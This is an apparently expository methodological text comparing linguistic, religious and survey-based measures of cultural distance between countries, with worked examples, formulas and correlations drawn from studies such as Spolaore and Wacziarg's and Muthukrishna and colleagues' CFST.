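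The weighted cognate distance has a mean of 0.599 and a standard deviation of 0.268, so its values are far more spread out than those of the tree-based distance. Its main drawback is that Dyen and colleagues included only Indo-European languages, which leaves out Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Turkish. It covers 63 countries, or 1,953 pairs. Even India can be left out, because a large minority of its people speak languages from other families.

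The two weighted measures correlate at 0.82 across the 1,035 pairs for which both exist, so they share about two thirds of their variance. This agreement supports using the tree to compare countries such as Germany and Spain, but most of the world's pairs have languages from different families, and the tree can't be checked this way for them because they have no cognate distance.

The Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP) covers far more languages because it compares the sounds of words instead of relying on linguists' judgments. Its word lists, written in a standard phonetic code, cover 6,117 languages in van der Goot and colleagues' toolkit. For each meaning, a program counts the fewest single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one language's word into the other's (the Levenshtein distance), then divides by the length of the longer word.

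The first three entries for West Frisian and Danish show how this works:

| Meaning | West Frisian | Danish | Changes / length | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ik | yoy | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| you | do, yo | du | 1/2 and 2/2 | 0.75 |
| we | vEi | vi | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.69. West Frisian has two words for "you", and ASJP averages the distances for synonyms. By default, its software excludes known loanwords and requires words for at least 28 meanings. A common refinement divides the result by the average distance between words with different meanings, which corrects for chance resemblance between languages that use similar sounds.

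Similar sounds do not prove common descent. English "day" and Spanish "día" look related but have different origins, while true cognates can change so much that only a specialist recognises them. ASJP distances are therefore most informative for languages that separated fairly recently. For unrelated languages, small differences in distance are mostly due to chance. ASJP gives different distances to pairs that a language tree would all score as 1, but the order of those distances may not be meaningful.

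### Comparing grammar and sounds

Language technology researchers have their own measures, developed largely to predict whether a system trained on one language will work on another. The best known come from URIEL, a database that represents each language as lists of numbers, and lang2vec, the tool for querying it. Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024), who present an improved version of the database in *URIEL+*, explain that some lists record a language's location, some its family membership, and others its structural features. The structural lists are used to calculate typological distance, which measures differences in how languages work rather than where they came from.

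Each structural feature is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Suppose two languages have the answers (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Each list has three 1s, two of which are in the same positions in both lists, so the cosine of the angle between them is 2/3. The cosine distance is 1 minus this, or 0.33. The angle is 48°, which is 0.54 of a right angle.

Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, found that the original URIEL paper does not specify how it calculates distances. The lang2vec documentation uses cosine distance, while the URIEL documentation defines a distance equivalent to the angle between vectors. For this reason, van der Goot and colleagues calculate cosine distances from the features themselves instead of using the ready-made distances.

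Their toolkit gives the following distances for two language pairs, with every measure scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Measure | West Frisian–Danish | Dutch–Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Family tree (Glottolog) | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Word lists (ASJP) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Grammar (Grambank) | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Grammar and sounds (lang2vec) | 0.16 | 0.32 |

All four measures agree on which pair is closer, but this is an easy case. Across all the language pairs with data, ASJP and tree distances correlate at 0.47, while lang2vec correlates at only 0.14 with the tree and 0.09 with ASJP. Missing data explain much of lang2vec's weak correlation with the other measures. When lang2vec fills the gaps with values from similar languages, its correlation with the tree rises to 0.47, but the filled and unfilled versions correlate with each other at only 0.48. Two researchers who both report "lang2vec distance"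 may therefore be using quite different measures.

Typological distances are useful for some technical purposes. Van der Goot and colleagues trained language-processing models on 64 languages and tested them on 126. The further apart two languages were in Grambank, a database of grammatical features, the worse the models tended to be at analysing sentence structure (r = −0.45). The case for using these distances as a proxy for cultural distance is much weaker. Turkish and Japanese both put the verb at the end of the sentence, but this doesn't suggest that Turks and Japanese have similar values. A test of AI should use typological distance only if the test is about language itself, for example to check whether a model's errors come from unfamiliar grammar.

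### When language and culture separate

Muthukrishna and colleagues consider linguistic distance a better proxy for cultural distance than genetic distance is, because language is a core part of culture and the lack of a common language can isolate groups. However, people can adopt a new language without adopting all of its speakers' beliefs.

Hungary is the standard example of a country that a language tree places far from nearby countries. The Magyars conquered the area and imposed a Uralic language, but Spolaore and Wacziarg note that they left few genes behind and that Hungarians are genetically very close to Poles. Hungarian shares no nodes with Polish or German, so the tree puts Hungary as far from Poland and Austria as from Japan. This distance doesn't reflect the thousand years that Hungarians have lived beside Poles and Austrians.

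In the Americas the error usually goes the other way. European languages replaced most indigenous languages, and the descendants of enslaved Africans do not speak the West African languages of their ancestors. Mexico and Spain have a distance of 0 when measured by their largest languages, although much of Mexico's population has indigenous ancestry. Conquest can therefore make neighbours look unrelated and countries on different continents look identical. Because the errors run in both directions, rescaling the distances cannot remove them.

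Countries that share a language, such as Argentina and Colombia, also occupy the same position on a language tree. *Shared Cultural History as a Predictor of Political and Economic Changes* distinguishes them by treating national varieties of a language as dialects and using historical records to date when they separated. For colonies in the Americas, the date is either the founding of the colony or its independence. These dates can differ by more than a century, so the choice matters, but even a rough date is enough to tell the countries apart. The resulting distance therefore measures political separation as much as linguistic difference.

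Labels can also hide differences within a language. "Arabic" covers spoken varieties from Morocco to Iraq whose speakers often struggle to understand each other, but van der Goot and colleagues' toolkit converts the general label to Standard Arabic. Hindi and Urdu, by contrast, have separate names but are very similar in everyday speech.

Tree-based distance also ignores how long ago languages split. English and Hindi share one node, as do Japanese and Okinawan, which belong to the small Japonic family, so both pairs have a distance of 0.97. Yet linguists usually date the Japonic split to roughly the last 2,000 years, while the ancestors of English and Hindi separated several thousand years earlier. The number of shared nodes also depends on how finely linguists have divided a family, so two close relatives in a family with many subdivisions can share more nodes than equally close relatives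 in a family with few.

Word-based distances reduce this problem because words keep changing after languages split. Some researchers have used these distances to estimate when languages separated, but this assumes that vocabulary changes at a similar rate everywhere, which linguists dispute.

### Choosing a linguistic distance

If language matters as a barrier, the best measure is how easily people can communicate. The share of people who speak each language, including as a second language, measures this directly. Chiswick and Miller (2005), in *Linguistic distance*, instead measured how hard Americans find it to learn other languages. Their scale is anchored to English, so it can't give the distance between two other languages. They found that, other things being equal, immigrants to the United States and Canada spoke poorer English if their own language was further from it.

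Weighted tree distance is a reasonable default proxy for cultural distance because it covers most countries and has a clear link to common descent. A weighted ASJP distance is a good check on it, since it uses different evidence and distinguishes more finely between related languages. If a sample contains only Indo-European-speaking countries, cognate distance is probably better than either. L1 alone is hard to recommend because it has only five levels and gives its lowest score to any two countries that share an official language, even if few of their people speak it.

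## Measuring religious distance between countries

Researchers calculate religious distance much like tree-based linguistic distance. They choose a classification of religions, count the branches that two religions share, and look up how many people in each country belong to each religion. They then compare either the largest religion in each country or all the religions, weighted by their shares of the population.

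The argument from inheritance is weaker for religion than for language. Spolaore and Wacziarg point out that several major religions are fairly recent, that conquest and conversion have spread them, and that people can change their religion more easily than their language. Most Indonesians and Moroccans are Muslims, but not because they share recent ancestors. But religions have rules about marriage, food and inheriting property, so a shared religion could make two populations more alike even if they are unrelated.

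### Two trees of religions

Spolaore and Wacziarg use two classifications of religions. Mecham, Fearon and Laitin compiled one in 2006, and the other comes from the World Christian Database (WCD), which estimates religious membership around the world. Both are trees that separate "Near Eastern monotheistic" religions from "Asia-born" ones and then divide each group further. In the Mecham tree, a Lutheran belongs to five nodes: Near Eastern monotheism, Christianity, Western Catholicism, Protestantism and Lutheranism. The WCD tree stops at Protestantism and has at most three nodes on any branch.

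The distance formula is the one for languages, with 5 or 3 in place of 15. If members of the same group count as sharing every node, the two trees give these distances:

| Pair of religions | Mecham tree: shared nodes | Distance | WCD tree: shared nodes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutheran–Baptist | 4 | 0.45 | 3 | 0 |
| Lutheran–Roman Catholic | 3 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Roman Catholic–Greek Orthodox | 2 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.58 |
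| Sunni–Shia | 2 | 0.77 | 3 | 0 |
| Roman Catholic–Sunni | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Hindu–Buddhist | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Roman Catholic–Hindu | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Saudi Arabia and Iran are identical in the WCD tree if one compares only their largest religions, but 0.77 apart in the Mecham tree. The choice of tree could therefore determine the result of a test that includes several Muslim countries.

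Some of the branches are questionable. The Mecham tree gives each national Orthodox church its own branch, so Romanian and Bulgarian Orthodox Christians are as far apart as Catholics and Lutherans, although they share a doctrine and differ mainly in who runs their church. The WCD tree makes the Bahá'í faith unrelated to Islam, even though it grew out of a Shia movement in nineteenth-century Iran. Both trees divide Christianity more finely than Hinduism; the Mecham tree, for example, has eight kinds of Protestant and one kind of Hindu.

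### The Dow and Karunaratna scale

Dow and Karunaratna's religion scale has the same structure as their language scale. One item measures the closest match between two countries' major religions, and two measure how common each country's main religion is in the other. Gerschewski (2013), in *Improving on the Kogut and Singh metric of psychic distance*, notes that their country data came from standard references such as the CIA World Factbook.

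For comparing two religions, a five-level scale is about as detailed as the alternatives, since the Mecham tree allows six values and the WCD tree four. The scale loses more detail when it compares countries. Nigeria has very large Muslim and Christian populations, so an item based on the closest match can place it near both Saudi Arabia and Great Britain. The other two items correct for this only in broad bands.

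Carichon and colleagues also took the religious distances for their recipe study from Dow's website, and found that these distances correlated significantly with differences between recipes. Gerschewski advises against using the Kogut–Singh formula to combine the religion scale with Dow and Karunaratna's other scales, and recommends standardising each scale and adding the results instead. The formula starts from a score for each country, whereas these scales already measure differences between two countries.

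### Malaysia and Singapore

The choice between the largest religion and all religions matters most for mixed countries. The 2020 censuses of Malaysia and Singapore give these shares (Singapore's figures cover residents aged 15 and over):

| Religion | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 63.5% | 15.6% |
| Buddhist | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| Christian | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| Hindu | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Taoist | – | 8.8% |
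| None, other or unknown | 2.6% | 20.6% |

The largest religious group is Muslims in Malaysia and Buddhists in Singapore. The two religions share no nodes, so the distance between the two countries is 1, the maximum. Yet fewer than a third of Singaporeans are Buddhists, and each country has a sizeable minority that follows the other's largest religion.

For the weighted distance, we can pick one random person from each country and compare their religions using the WCD tree. To keep the calculation short, we treat all Christians as one group and assume that people in the last row of the table share no part of the tree with anyone.

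| What the two people are | Shared nodes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same religion | 3 | 0.177 |
| Buddhist and Taoist | 2 | 0.016 |
| Muslim and Christian, or Hindu and Buddhist or Taoist | 1 | 0.168 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.638 |

The expected number of shared nodes is 3 × 0.177 + 2 × 0.016 + 1 × 0.168, or 0.73. The distance is √((3 − 0.73)/3), or 0.87.

Adding Thailand, where about 93% of people are Buddhists and 5% are Muslims, shows how much the choice of method matters. Comparing only the largest religions gives Singapore a distance of 0 from Thailand and 1 from Malaysia, the largest possible difference. The weighted distances are 0.79 and 0.87, which make Singapore only slightly closer to Thailand. That seems reasonable.

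The weighted distance has the same drawback here as it did for Belgium's languages. Two random Singaporeans are about 0.87 apart, about as far as a Singaporean and a Malaysian, and further than a Singaporean and a Thai.

### How much the versions disagree

Two trees and two ways of comparing countries give four versions of religious distance. Spolaore and Wacziarg calculated how closely they agree:

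| Versions compared | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest religion and weighted, Mecham tree | 0.84 | 70% |
| Largest religion and weighted, WCD tree | 0.82 | 67% |
| Weighted, Mecham and WCD trees | 0.78 | 61% |
| Weighted Mecham and largest religion WCD | 0.70 | 49% |
| Largest religion, Mecham and WCD trees | 0.64 | 41% |
| Largest religion Mecham and weighted WCD | 0.62 | 39% |

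The largest-group and weighted versions of the tree distance correlate at 0.93 for languages, so the choice between them matters more for religion. Religious distances from different trees correlate at 0.78 when weighted and at 0.64 when based on each country's largest religion, so weighting makes the choice of tree matter less, which is a good reason to prefer it. The distances differ partly because the trees have different branches and partly because each tree comes with its own estimates of how many people belong to each religion.

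The choice of version can also change the conclusion. Spolaore and Wacziarg tested whether genetic distance predicts religious distance once geography is held constant. With the weighted Mecham version, they found a clear relation: country pairs one standard deviation further apart genetically were, on average, 0.15 standard deviations further apart in religion. With the largest-religion WCD version, the figure was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, though the two regressions covered somewhat different sets of countries.

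The Mecham version covers 157 countries and the WCD version covers 197. Weighted religious distance averages 0.85 with the Mecham tree and 0.75 with the WCD tree, compared with 0.97 for linguistic distance, so fewer country pairs are near the maximum. This makes religious distance better for ranking them, provided that the ranking is meaningful.

### Do people of the same religion give similar answers?

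All these measures assume that people of the same religion have similar values. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) tested this with WVS answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. It grouped people by country, religion and religious commitment, then measured the distances between groups with CFST.

People with the same religion and a similar level of commitment gave more similar answers, both within a country and across borders. This held when White and colleagues left out questions about overtly religious values, so the similarity extended beyond religious belief. It also held after they controlled for demographic characteristics, geographic and linguistic distance, and government restrictions on religion. Distances between denominations of the same religion reflected their historical descent, which gives some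 support for using a tree to measure religious distance.

But the country people lived in predicted their answers better than their religion did. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the study, Norenzayan describes the differences between countries as much larger than those between religions. *A New Way to Look at the Data* measured how much the answers of different groups overlap. It also found that countries were, on average, less similar to each other than religious denominations were, or than groups that differed in age, gender, education or income.

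On average, a Christian Nigerian is likely to answer questions about values more like a Muslim Nigerian than like a Christian Swede. A weighted religious distance assumes the opposite, because it counts only religion and treats the two Christians as close or identical. Religious distance can therefore be a valid but weak proxy for differences in values, since two countries with the same religion can still have very different values.

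### Belonging, believing and practising

Lutherans are the largest religious group in both Denmark and Namibia, so the largest-religion distance between the two countries is 0 with either tree. Many Danes belong to the national church but attend only for baptisms, weddings and funerals. Membership figures count them the same as people who go every Sunday.

White and colleagues found that people with little religious commitment resembled each other across countries and differed from highly religious people. A Dane who belongs to the church but rarely attends may therefore have more in common with a secular Czech than with a devout Lutheran in Namibia, although a religious tree would place the Dane closer to the Lutheran.

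Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues found an even larger role for religiosity in *Religion and global cultural diversity*, which combined the WVS with the European Values Study to cover 640,110 people in 117 countries. The importance people attached to religion varied between countries 5 to 10 times as much as the importance they attached to family, politics or work. Some of the variation in religious values came from differences between Christians, Muslims, Jews, Buddhists and Hindus, but a large part came from how strongly people engaged with religion, regardless of which one.

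*Supporting Information for Religion and global cultural diversity* removes the average differences between denominations from people's answers and compares countries again. Religious values still differ more between countries than any other values. A measure of religious distance that uses only affiliation leaves out this remaining variation, which is a serious gap because countries differ most on religious values.

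Adding a measure of religiosity would help, but researchers have to choose between belief and attendance. According to *Do religious beliefs matter for economic values*, belief matters more for patriarchal and pro-market values, while attendance matters more for thrift, lawfulness and trust in institutions. Both measures require survey data. Where a full survey exists, researchers could use it to calculate cultural distance directly, so a religiosity measure is most useful for countries where only a few survey questions are available.

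### The unaffiliated

People without a religion have no natural place in a tree of religions. Both trees give them a separate top-level category, at the maximum distance from every religion. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people are Roman Catholics and half have no religion. With the WCD tree, the weighted distance depends entirely on how the researcher treats the second half:

| Treatment of people without a religion | Distance |
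|---|---|
| Leave them out and rescale the shares | 0 |
| Count them as one group, like a religion | 0.71 |
| Count them as sharing nothing, even with each other | 0.87 |

White and colleagues found that non-religious people in different countries share values, which supports counting them as one group. There is less support for treating this group as equally far from every religion. LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* (2021), which summarises the same study, reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people in many respects, while Hindus, Druze and people who worship ancestors were far from them. Part of that contrast may reflect where people live. Most Hindus live in India, so it is hard to separate the influence of Hinduism from that of the country.

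*A Threat to the Occident?* avoids some of this problem by comparing groups within four Western European countries. Muslim immigrants valued tradition, conformity and security most, Christian natives less, and non-religious natives least. Neither tree can show that Christians are closer than Muslims to the non-religious on these values. But the Muslims were immigrants, so their answers may partly reflect the countries they or their parents came from.

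### Traditions that do not fit the categories

Calculating shares of adherents assumes that each person has one religion and knows which it is. This works reasonably well for Christianity and Islam, but badly for much of East Asia. *Cross-national variation in faith sharing across religious traditions* explains that the words for "religion" in Japan and Hong Kong were coined in the nineteenth century in response to Christian missions, and originally covered Buddhism but not Confucianism, Taoism, Shinto or folk religion. Most Japanese people buy amulets and pray at shrines for good luck, but about half say they are not religious.

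Japan's position therefore depends on whether the data come from surveys or from religious organisations. If a survey asks people whether they have a religion, the largest group may be "none", which puts Japan at distance 1 from Buddhist Thailand. The membership totals that religious organisations report add up to more than Japan's population, because many people are counted as both Shinto and Buddhist. The WCD tree has a top-level category for people who profess two religions, but that category is at the maximum distance from both.

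Chinese folk religion, which combines ancestor worship and local gods with Buddhist, Taoist and Confucian elements, raises a similar difficulty. The WCD tree includes it as "Chinese Universists", next to Buddhism and Taoism. The Mecham tree has no such branch, so a researcher has to classify its followers as Taoist, Buddhist, "traditional" or "other". Classifying them as "traditional" puts them in the same category as followers of local religions in West Africa, with whom they have no historical connection.

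Misclassifying people's religion could cause large errors in measured distance. UBC Psychology reports that followers of Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and Hinduism tended to give similar answers, and that they differed more from followers of folk traditions than from each other. A census that confuses Buddhists with followers of folk religions may therefore cause a larger error than one that confuses Buddhists with Christians. Tests that include China, Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam or South Korea are worth repeating with another source of religious shares, or without these countries.

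### Which religions count as close?

Both trees place Islam nearer to Christianity than to Hinduism. This makes sense for scripture and theology, since Christians and Muslims both believe in one God and revere many of the same prophets. It is much harder to justify when the distances are used to study differences in family norms.

With the Mecham tree and each country's largest religion, Pakistan is closer to Ireland (0.89) than to India (1), but neither of two comparisons of marriage customs puts Pakistan closest to Ireland. In Pakistan and northern India, parents often arrange marriages, and a bride commonly moves in with her husband's family. Both customs are rare in Ireland, so on these norms Pakistan is much closer to India. Marriage between cousins is very common in Pakistan, but northern Indian Hindus traditionally avoid it and the Catholic Church long restricted it, so on this norm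 India and Ireland are the most similar pair.

Comparing religions by food can give yet another ranking of which are closest. Muslims and many Jews avoid pork and many Hindus avoid beef, while most Christians eat both. A test that uses recipes might therefore find large differences between Christian and Muslim countries that reflect dietary rules and have little to do with other values.

Cultural Infusion's *How Different Are Religions, Really?* proposes basing distances between religions on survey answers instead. This replaces assumptions about which religions are similar with evidence about their followers. But if a researcher uses these distances as a proxy for survey-based distance, the two are bound to agree somewhat because both come from the same kind of data. The method would also attribute national differences to any religion whose followers live mostly in one country.

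A simpler check is to ignore the branches and set the distance between any two different religions to 1. The distance between two countries is then the probability that two random people, one from each, have different religions. For Malaysia and Singapore it is 0.82. If a test gives the same result with this measure as with a tree, the result does not depend on whether Islam is closer to Christianity or to Hinduism. If the result appears only with a tree, the researcher needs to explain why the branches should affect the outcome.

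The weighted Mecham distance is a sensible starting point for most purposes because it separates Sunni from Shia Islam and makes fuller use of each country's religious mix. Spolaore and Wacziarg also prefer the Mecham classification because it is more detailed, but they did not think the versions agreed closely enough to rely on just one. A researcher should report at least one other version, along with the source and year of the religious shares and how people without a religion were counted.

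## Measuring cultural distance from survey answers

Researchers judge geographic, linguistic and religious distances by comparing them with distances calculated from survey answers. But survey-based distances differ in their formulas and in the questions they use. The number of questions ranges from ten, on topics such as religion and trust, to almost a hundred, on most areas of life.

### The Kogut–Singh index

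Hofstede scored countries on a few cultural dimensions, originally from surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. The original four were power distance (how far people accept an unequal distribution of power), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Kogut and Singh turned these scores into a distance:

distance = (1/d) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Vᵢ

Here d is the number of dimensions, xᵢ and yᵢ are the two countries' scores on dimension i, and Vᵢ is the variance of that dimension across countries. Dividing by the variance stops a dimension with widely spread scores from dominating the total.

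| | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 69 | 38 | 49 | 76 |
| Turkey | 66 | 37 | 45 | 85 |
| United States | 40 | 91 | 62 | 46 |

If every dimension had a variance of 400, the distance between Brazil and Turkey would be (9 + 1 + 16 + 81) / (4 × 400), or 0.07. Brazil would be 2.95 from the United States and Turkey 3.38. The index would therefore make Brazil and Turkey look almost identical.

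Muthukrishna and colleagues chose Brazil and Turkey to show that averages can hide differences in how much answers vary. Beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians than among Turks, and the two countries are at opposite ends in research on how strictly societies enforce their norms. Suppose 45% of Brazilians agree with a statement, 45% disagree and 10% are neutral, while 25% of Turks agree, 25% disagree and 50% are neutral. A formula based on averages gives a distance of 0, but CFST gives 0.09.

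These percentages are invented, but the real data also separate the two countries. Brazil's CFST from the United States is 0.072 and Turkey's is 0.120, and more than 30 countries lie between them on the American scale. Some questions have no meaningful average. For example, the WVS asks people what their country should give priority to: maintaining order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech.

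Hofstede's scores are also old. Wharton's *2023 Update to Longitudinal Cross-National Distance Data* (2023) describes a dataset that rebuilds the four dimensions from WVS questions for 1990 to 2018. The rebuilt dimensions match Hofstede's only loosely. The dataset measures uncertainty avoidance, for example, with a question about whether one can trust most people or needs to be very careful. It also fills the years between surveys by interpolation, so a sudden change in values can look gradual.

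The Wharton dataset uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between dimensions. Suppose two standardised dimensions correlate at 0.8. If one country scores 1 higher than another on both, the straight-line distance is 1.41 but the Mahalanobis distance is only 1.05, because the two differences largely overlap. If it scores 1 higher on one dimension and 1 lower on the other, the straight-line distance is still 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance rises to 3.16 because that combination is unusual.

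### Distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map

The Inglehart–Welzel map gives each country two scores, one for traditional versus secular values and one for survival versus self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first as how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the second as how free people are to plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. The 2023 version covers 111 countries and societies, according to the German science news service idw. Researchers have also placed language models on the map.

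The distance between two countries with scores (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is the length of a straight line between them:

distance = √( (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² )

Countries at (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1.0), for example, are √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5, apart.

In *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2023) rebuilt Inglehart and Welzel's map from WVS answers in 54 countries, using the same ten measures. These cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, post-materialism (a preference for freedom and participation over order and economic security) and whether children should learn independence or obedience. They averaged each measure within each country, then used principal component analysis to reduce each country's ten averages to two scores.

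The two scores captured 71% of the variation between countries, so distances on the map leave out the other 29%. The second axis of the rebuilt map depended mainly on happiness and post-materialism, whereas the original's runs from traditional to secular values. De Benedictis and colleagues suggest this may be because they did not use survey weights or earlier waves of the WVS. Researchers who want distances on the standard map should therefore use the published country scores instead of recalculating them.

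Measures that take each question separately also miss which beliefs the same people tend to hold. De Benedictis and colleagues imagine two countries where half the people believe in God and half trust others. In one country the believers are the people who trust others, and in the other they are the people who don't. The two countries are identical on the map and by CFST, because the share of people giving each answer is the same.

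To capture this, De Benedictis and colleagues built a distance measure with two parts. The first compares the distribution of answers to each question, and has a correlation of 0.89 with distance on the map. The second compares the links between answers, and has a correlation of −0.03 with distance on the map. The links could therefore hold a lot of cultural information that other measures miss. But some of the differences in links may be noise, because ten measures have 45 possible links and most national samples contain only about 1,000 people.

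### Adding up 98 questions

Spolaore and Wacziarg avoid reducing culture to a few dimensions. For each yes/no question, they take the difference between the shares of people in two countries who said yes. For a question with more answers, they use

distance = √( Σⱼ (s₁ⱼ − s₂ⱼ)² )

where s₁ⱼ and s₂ⱼ are the shares of people in the two countries who gave answer j. They standardise the distances for each question to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all country pairs, then add them up over their 98 questions, which gives one total for each pair.

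The totals range from −90 to 118. A total of 0 means that two countries are as far apart as the average pair, not that they are identical. Because the averages depend on the sample, adding a country to the dataset changes the distances between all the others. The Kogut–Singh index has a similar problem, since each dimension's variance also depends on the sample. CFST depends only on the answers from the two countries being compared.

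Standardising gives every question equal weight, so a question on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ a lot. CFST averages the unstandardised distances, so questions with large differences count for more. The choice of formula may not matter much in practice, since Spolaore and Wacziarg repeated their analysis with two other formulas, including one like CFST, and got very similar results.

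### The cultural fixation index

For a yes/no question, CFST is

CFST = (p₁ − p₂)² / (4 · p̄ · (1 − p̄))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who say yes in the two countries and p̄ is the average of the two shares. If two thirds of people say yes in one country (67%) and one third in the other (33%), p̄ is 0.5 and CFST is (1/3)² / (4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.11.

If the two countries have equal populations, the value of 0.11 means that 11% of the variation in answers lies between the countries and 89% lies within them. Two people picked at random from the combined population give different answers with probability 0.5. Two people picked at random from the same country do so with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.444. The difference between these probabilities, as a share of the first, is (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.5, or 0.11.

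Anyone who programs CFST from the accepted manuscript by Muthukrishna and colleagues should check the result against this example, because the manuscript also prints a variance with the divisor s − 1, where s is the number of groups. With two groups, that divisor is 1 instead of 2, which doubles the distance in the example to 0.22. Two countries that disagreed completely would have a distance of 2, although the maximum should be 1.

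For a question with more than two answers, the formula is

CFST = Σₖ ((p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ) / 2)² / Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)

where k stands for each possible answer. This is how the invented question about Brazil and Turkey gives 0.09. The overall distance is the average over all questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated it from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014.

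The distances look small because the formula squares the differences. Japan's distance from the United States, 0.115, is about what would result if, on every question, 67% of people in one country and 33% in the other said yes. Canada's distance, 0.026, corresponds to 58% and 42%. Doubling the gap in percentage points around an average of 50% quadruples CFST, so a country with twice the CFST is not twice as different. Rank correlations avoid this problem.

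A gap of the same size also produces a higher CFST when the answer is rare. If 10% of people in one country and 1% in another say yes, CFST is 0.039. If 55% and 46% say yes, the gap is still nine percentage points, but CFST is only 0.008. Whether this is desirable depends on the question. A belief that almost nobody holds in one country may be better evidence of a cultural difference than a small gap on an issue that divides both countries.

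The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance* describes an online tool that calculates CFST for up to 63 countries, using surveys from 1981 to 2014. Users can also choose topics, such as politics, law, social relations or the arts.

### What recoding removes

Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers on the same side of a rating scale to limit the effect of differences in how people use such scales. A five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" became agree, neither and disagree. They allowed at most four categories per question, so they also combined answers such as "once a month" and "only holy days" for attendance at religious services.

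Merging answers can remove a large difference. Suppose 80% of people in one country call religion "very important" and 15% "rather important", while in another country the figures are 20% and 75%. If these two answers are merged, 95% of people in each country consider religion important, so CFST is 0. If they stay separate and the remaining 5% form one category, CFST is 0.33. The survey data alone can't show how much of that 0.33 reflects religion and how much reflects a reluctance to say "very".

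For one analysis in *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) used a different correction, measuring each person's answers relative to that person's own average. This preserves how much a person's answers differ between questions, but makes someone who cares strongly about everything look the same as someone who cares mildly about everything.

A researcher can calculate the distances with and without merging. If the ranking of country pairs by distance changes a lot, the result depends on an assumption about how people use rating scales.

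### Stability and validity

Muthukrishna and colleagues tested whether CFST depends on a few particular questions. They removed questions at random and recalculated the distances, repeating this 10,000 times for each proportion removed. With half the questions removed, the distances still correlated with the originals at 0.95 for the United States and 0.87 for China. They typically deviated by 0.013 for the United States and 0.026 for China. Japan and Norway differ by less than 0.013 in their distance from the United States, so half the questions are enough for a broad ranking but not for comparing countries with similar distances.

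These correlations are also higher than they would be between two separate sets of questions, because the full set includes the remaining half. If both halves vary equally, a correlation of 0.95 with the full set implies a correlation of about 0.81 between the halves. China's correlation of 0.87 with the full set implies only about 0.51 between the halves.

The test shows that the measure is stable but not that it is valid, because every half of the questions comes from the same survey. Removing questions at random cannot reveal a fault that all the questions share or a part of culture that the survey leaves out.

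Comparing survey distances with behaviour is a better check on validity. Muthukrishna and colleagues used data on how often people in different countries returned lost wallets and donated blood without payment. Countries further from the United States in their survey answers also differed more from it in returning wallets with money inside (r = 0.51) and in donating blood (r = 0.51). For distances from China, the correlations were 0.23 and −0.29, and the first was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that CFST from the United States reflects differences in behaviour as well as in survey answers, although national wealth could explain part of the relationship. There is much less evidence that CFST from China does so.

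Two populations may share values, such as their views on God and democracy, but differ in everyday habits, such as what they eat. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* measures similarity from Facebook users' interests in food and drink, and compares the results with the Inglehart–Welzel map. For a test that uses recipes, a distance based on food is probably more suitable than one based on answers about politics, though Facebook users are not a representative sample either.

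### Which questions, and what they mean

The choice of topic can change which countries are close. Spolaore and Wacziarg also calculated separate distances for each topic in the WVS:

| Topics compared | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptions of life and politics | 0.60 | 36% |
| Politics and religion | 0.48 | 23% |
| Family and religion | 0.40 | 16% |
| Work and politics | 0.28 | 8% |
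| Family and national identity | 0.20 | 4% |

Similar views about work are therefore a poor guide to whether two countries have similar politics. Part of the reason may be that distances are less reliable for topics with few questions, such as family with 7 and national identity with 3, compared with 32 for perceptions of life. Topics with more questions also count for more in the overall distance, which correlates at 0.88 with the distance for perceptions of life but at only 0.62 with the distance for family. Spolaore and Wacziarg chose questions for their coverage of countries, which does not guarantee that they represent culture evenly.

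Liew and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict which of two countries a person came from, and used its accuracy as a measure of distance. With only ten questions about personal values, the model was right 73% of the time for the United States and Japan, 75% for the United States and China, and 82% for Japan and China, which makes Japan and China the furthest apart. By CFST, which uses many more questions, the United States and China are the furthest apart (0.150, compared with 0.118 for Japan and China).

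The same question can mean different things in different countries. The WVS translates and adapts its questionnaire for each country, but "most people" might suggest strangers in one place and neighbours in another. People may also judge themselves against those around them, so a woman in Cairo who calls herself moderately traditional may be much more traditional than a woman in Stockholm who gives the same answer. Merging answers does not solve either problem.

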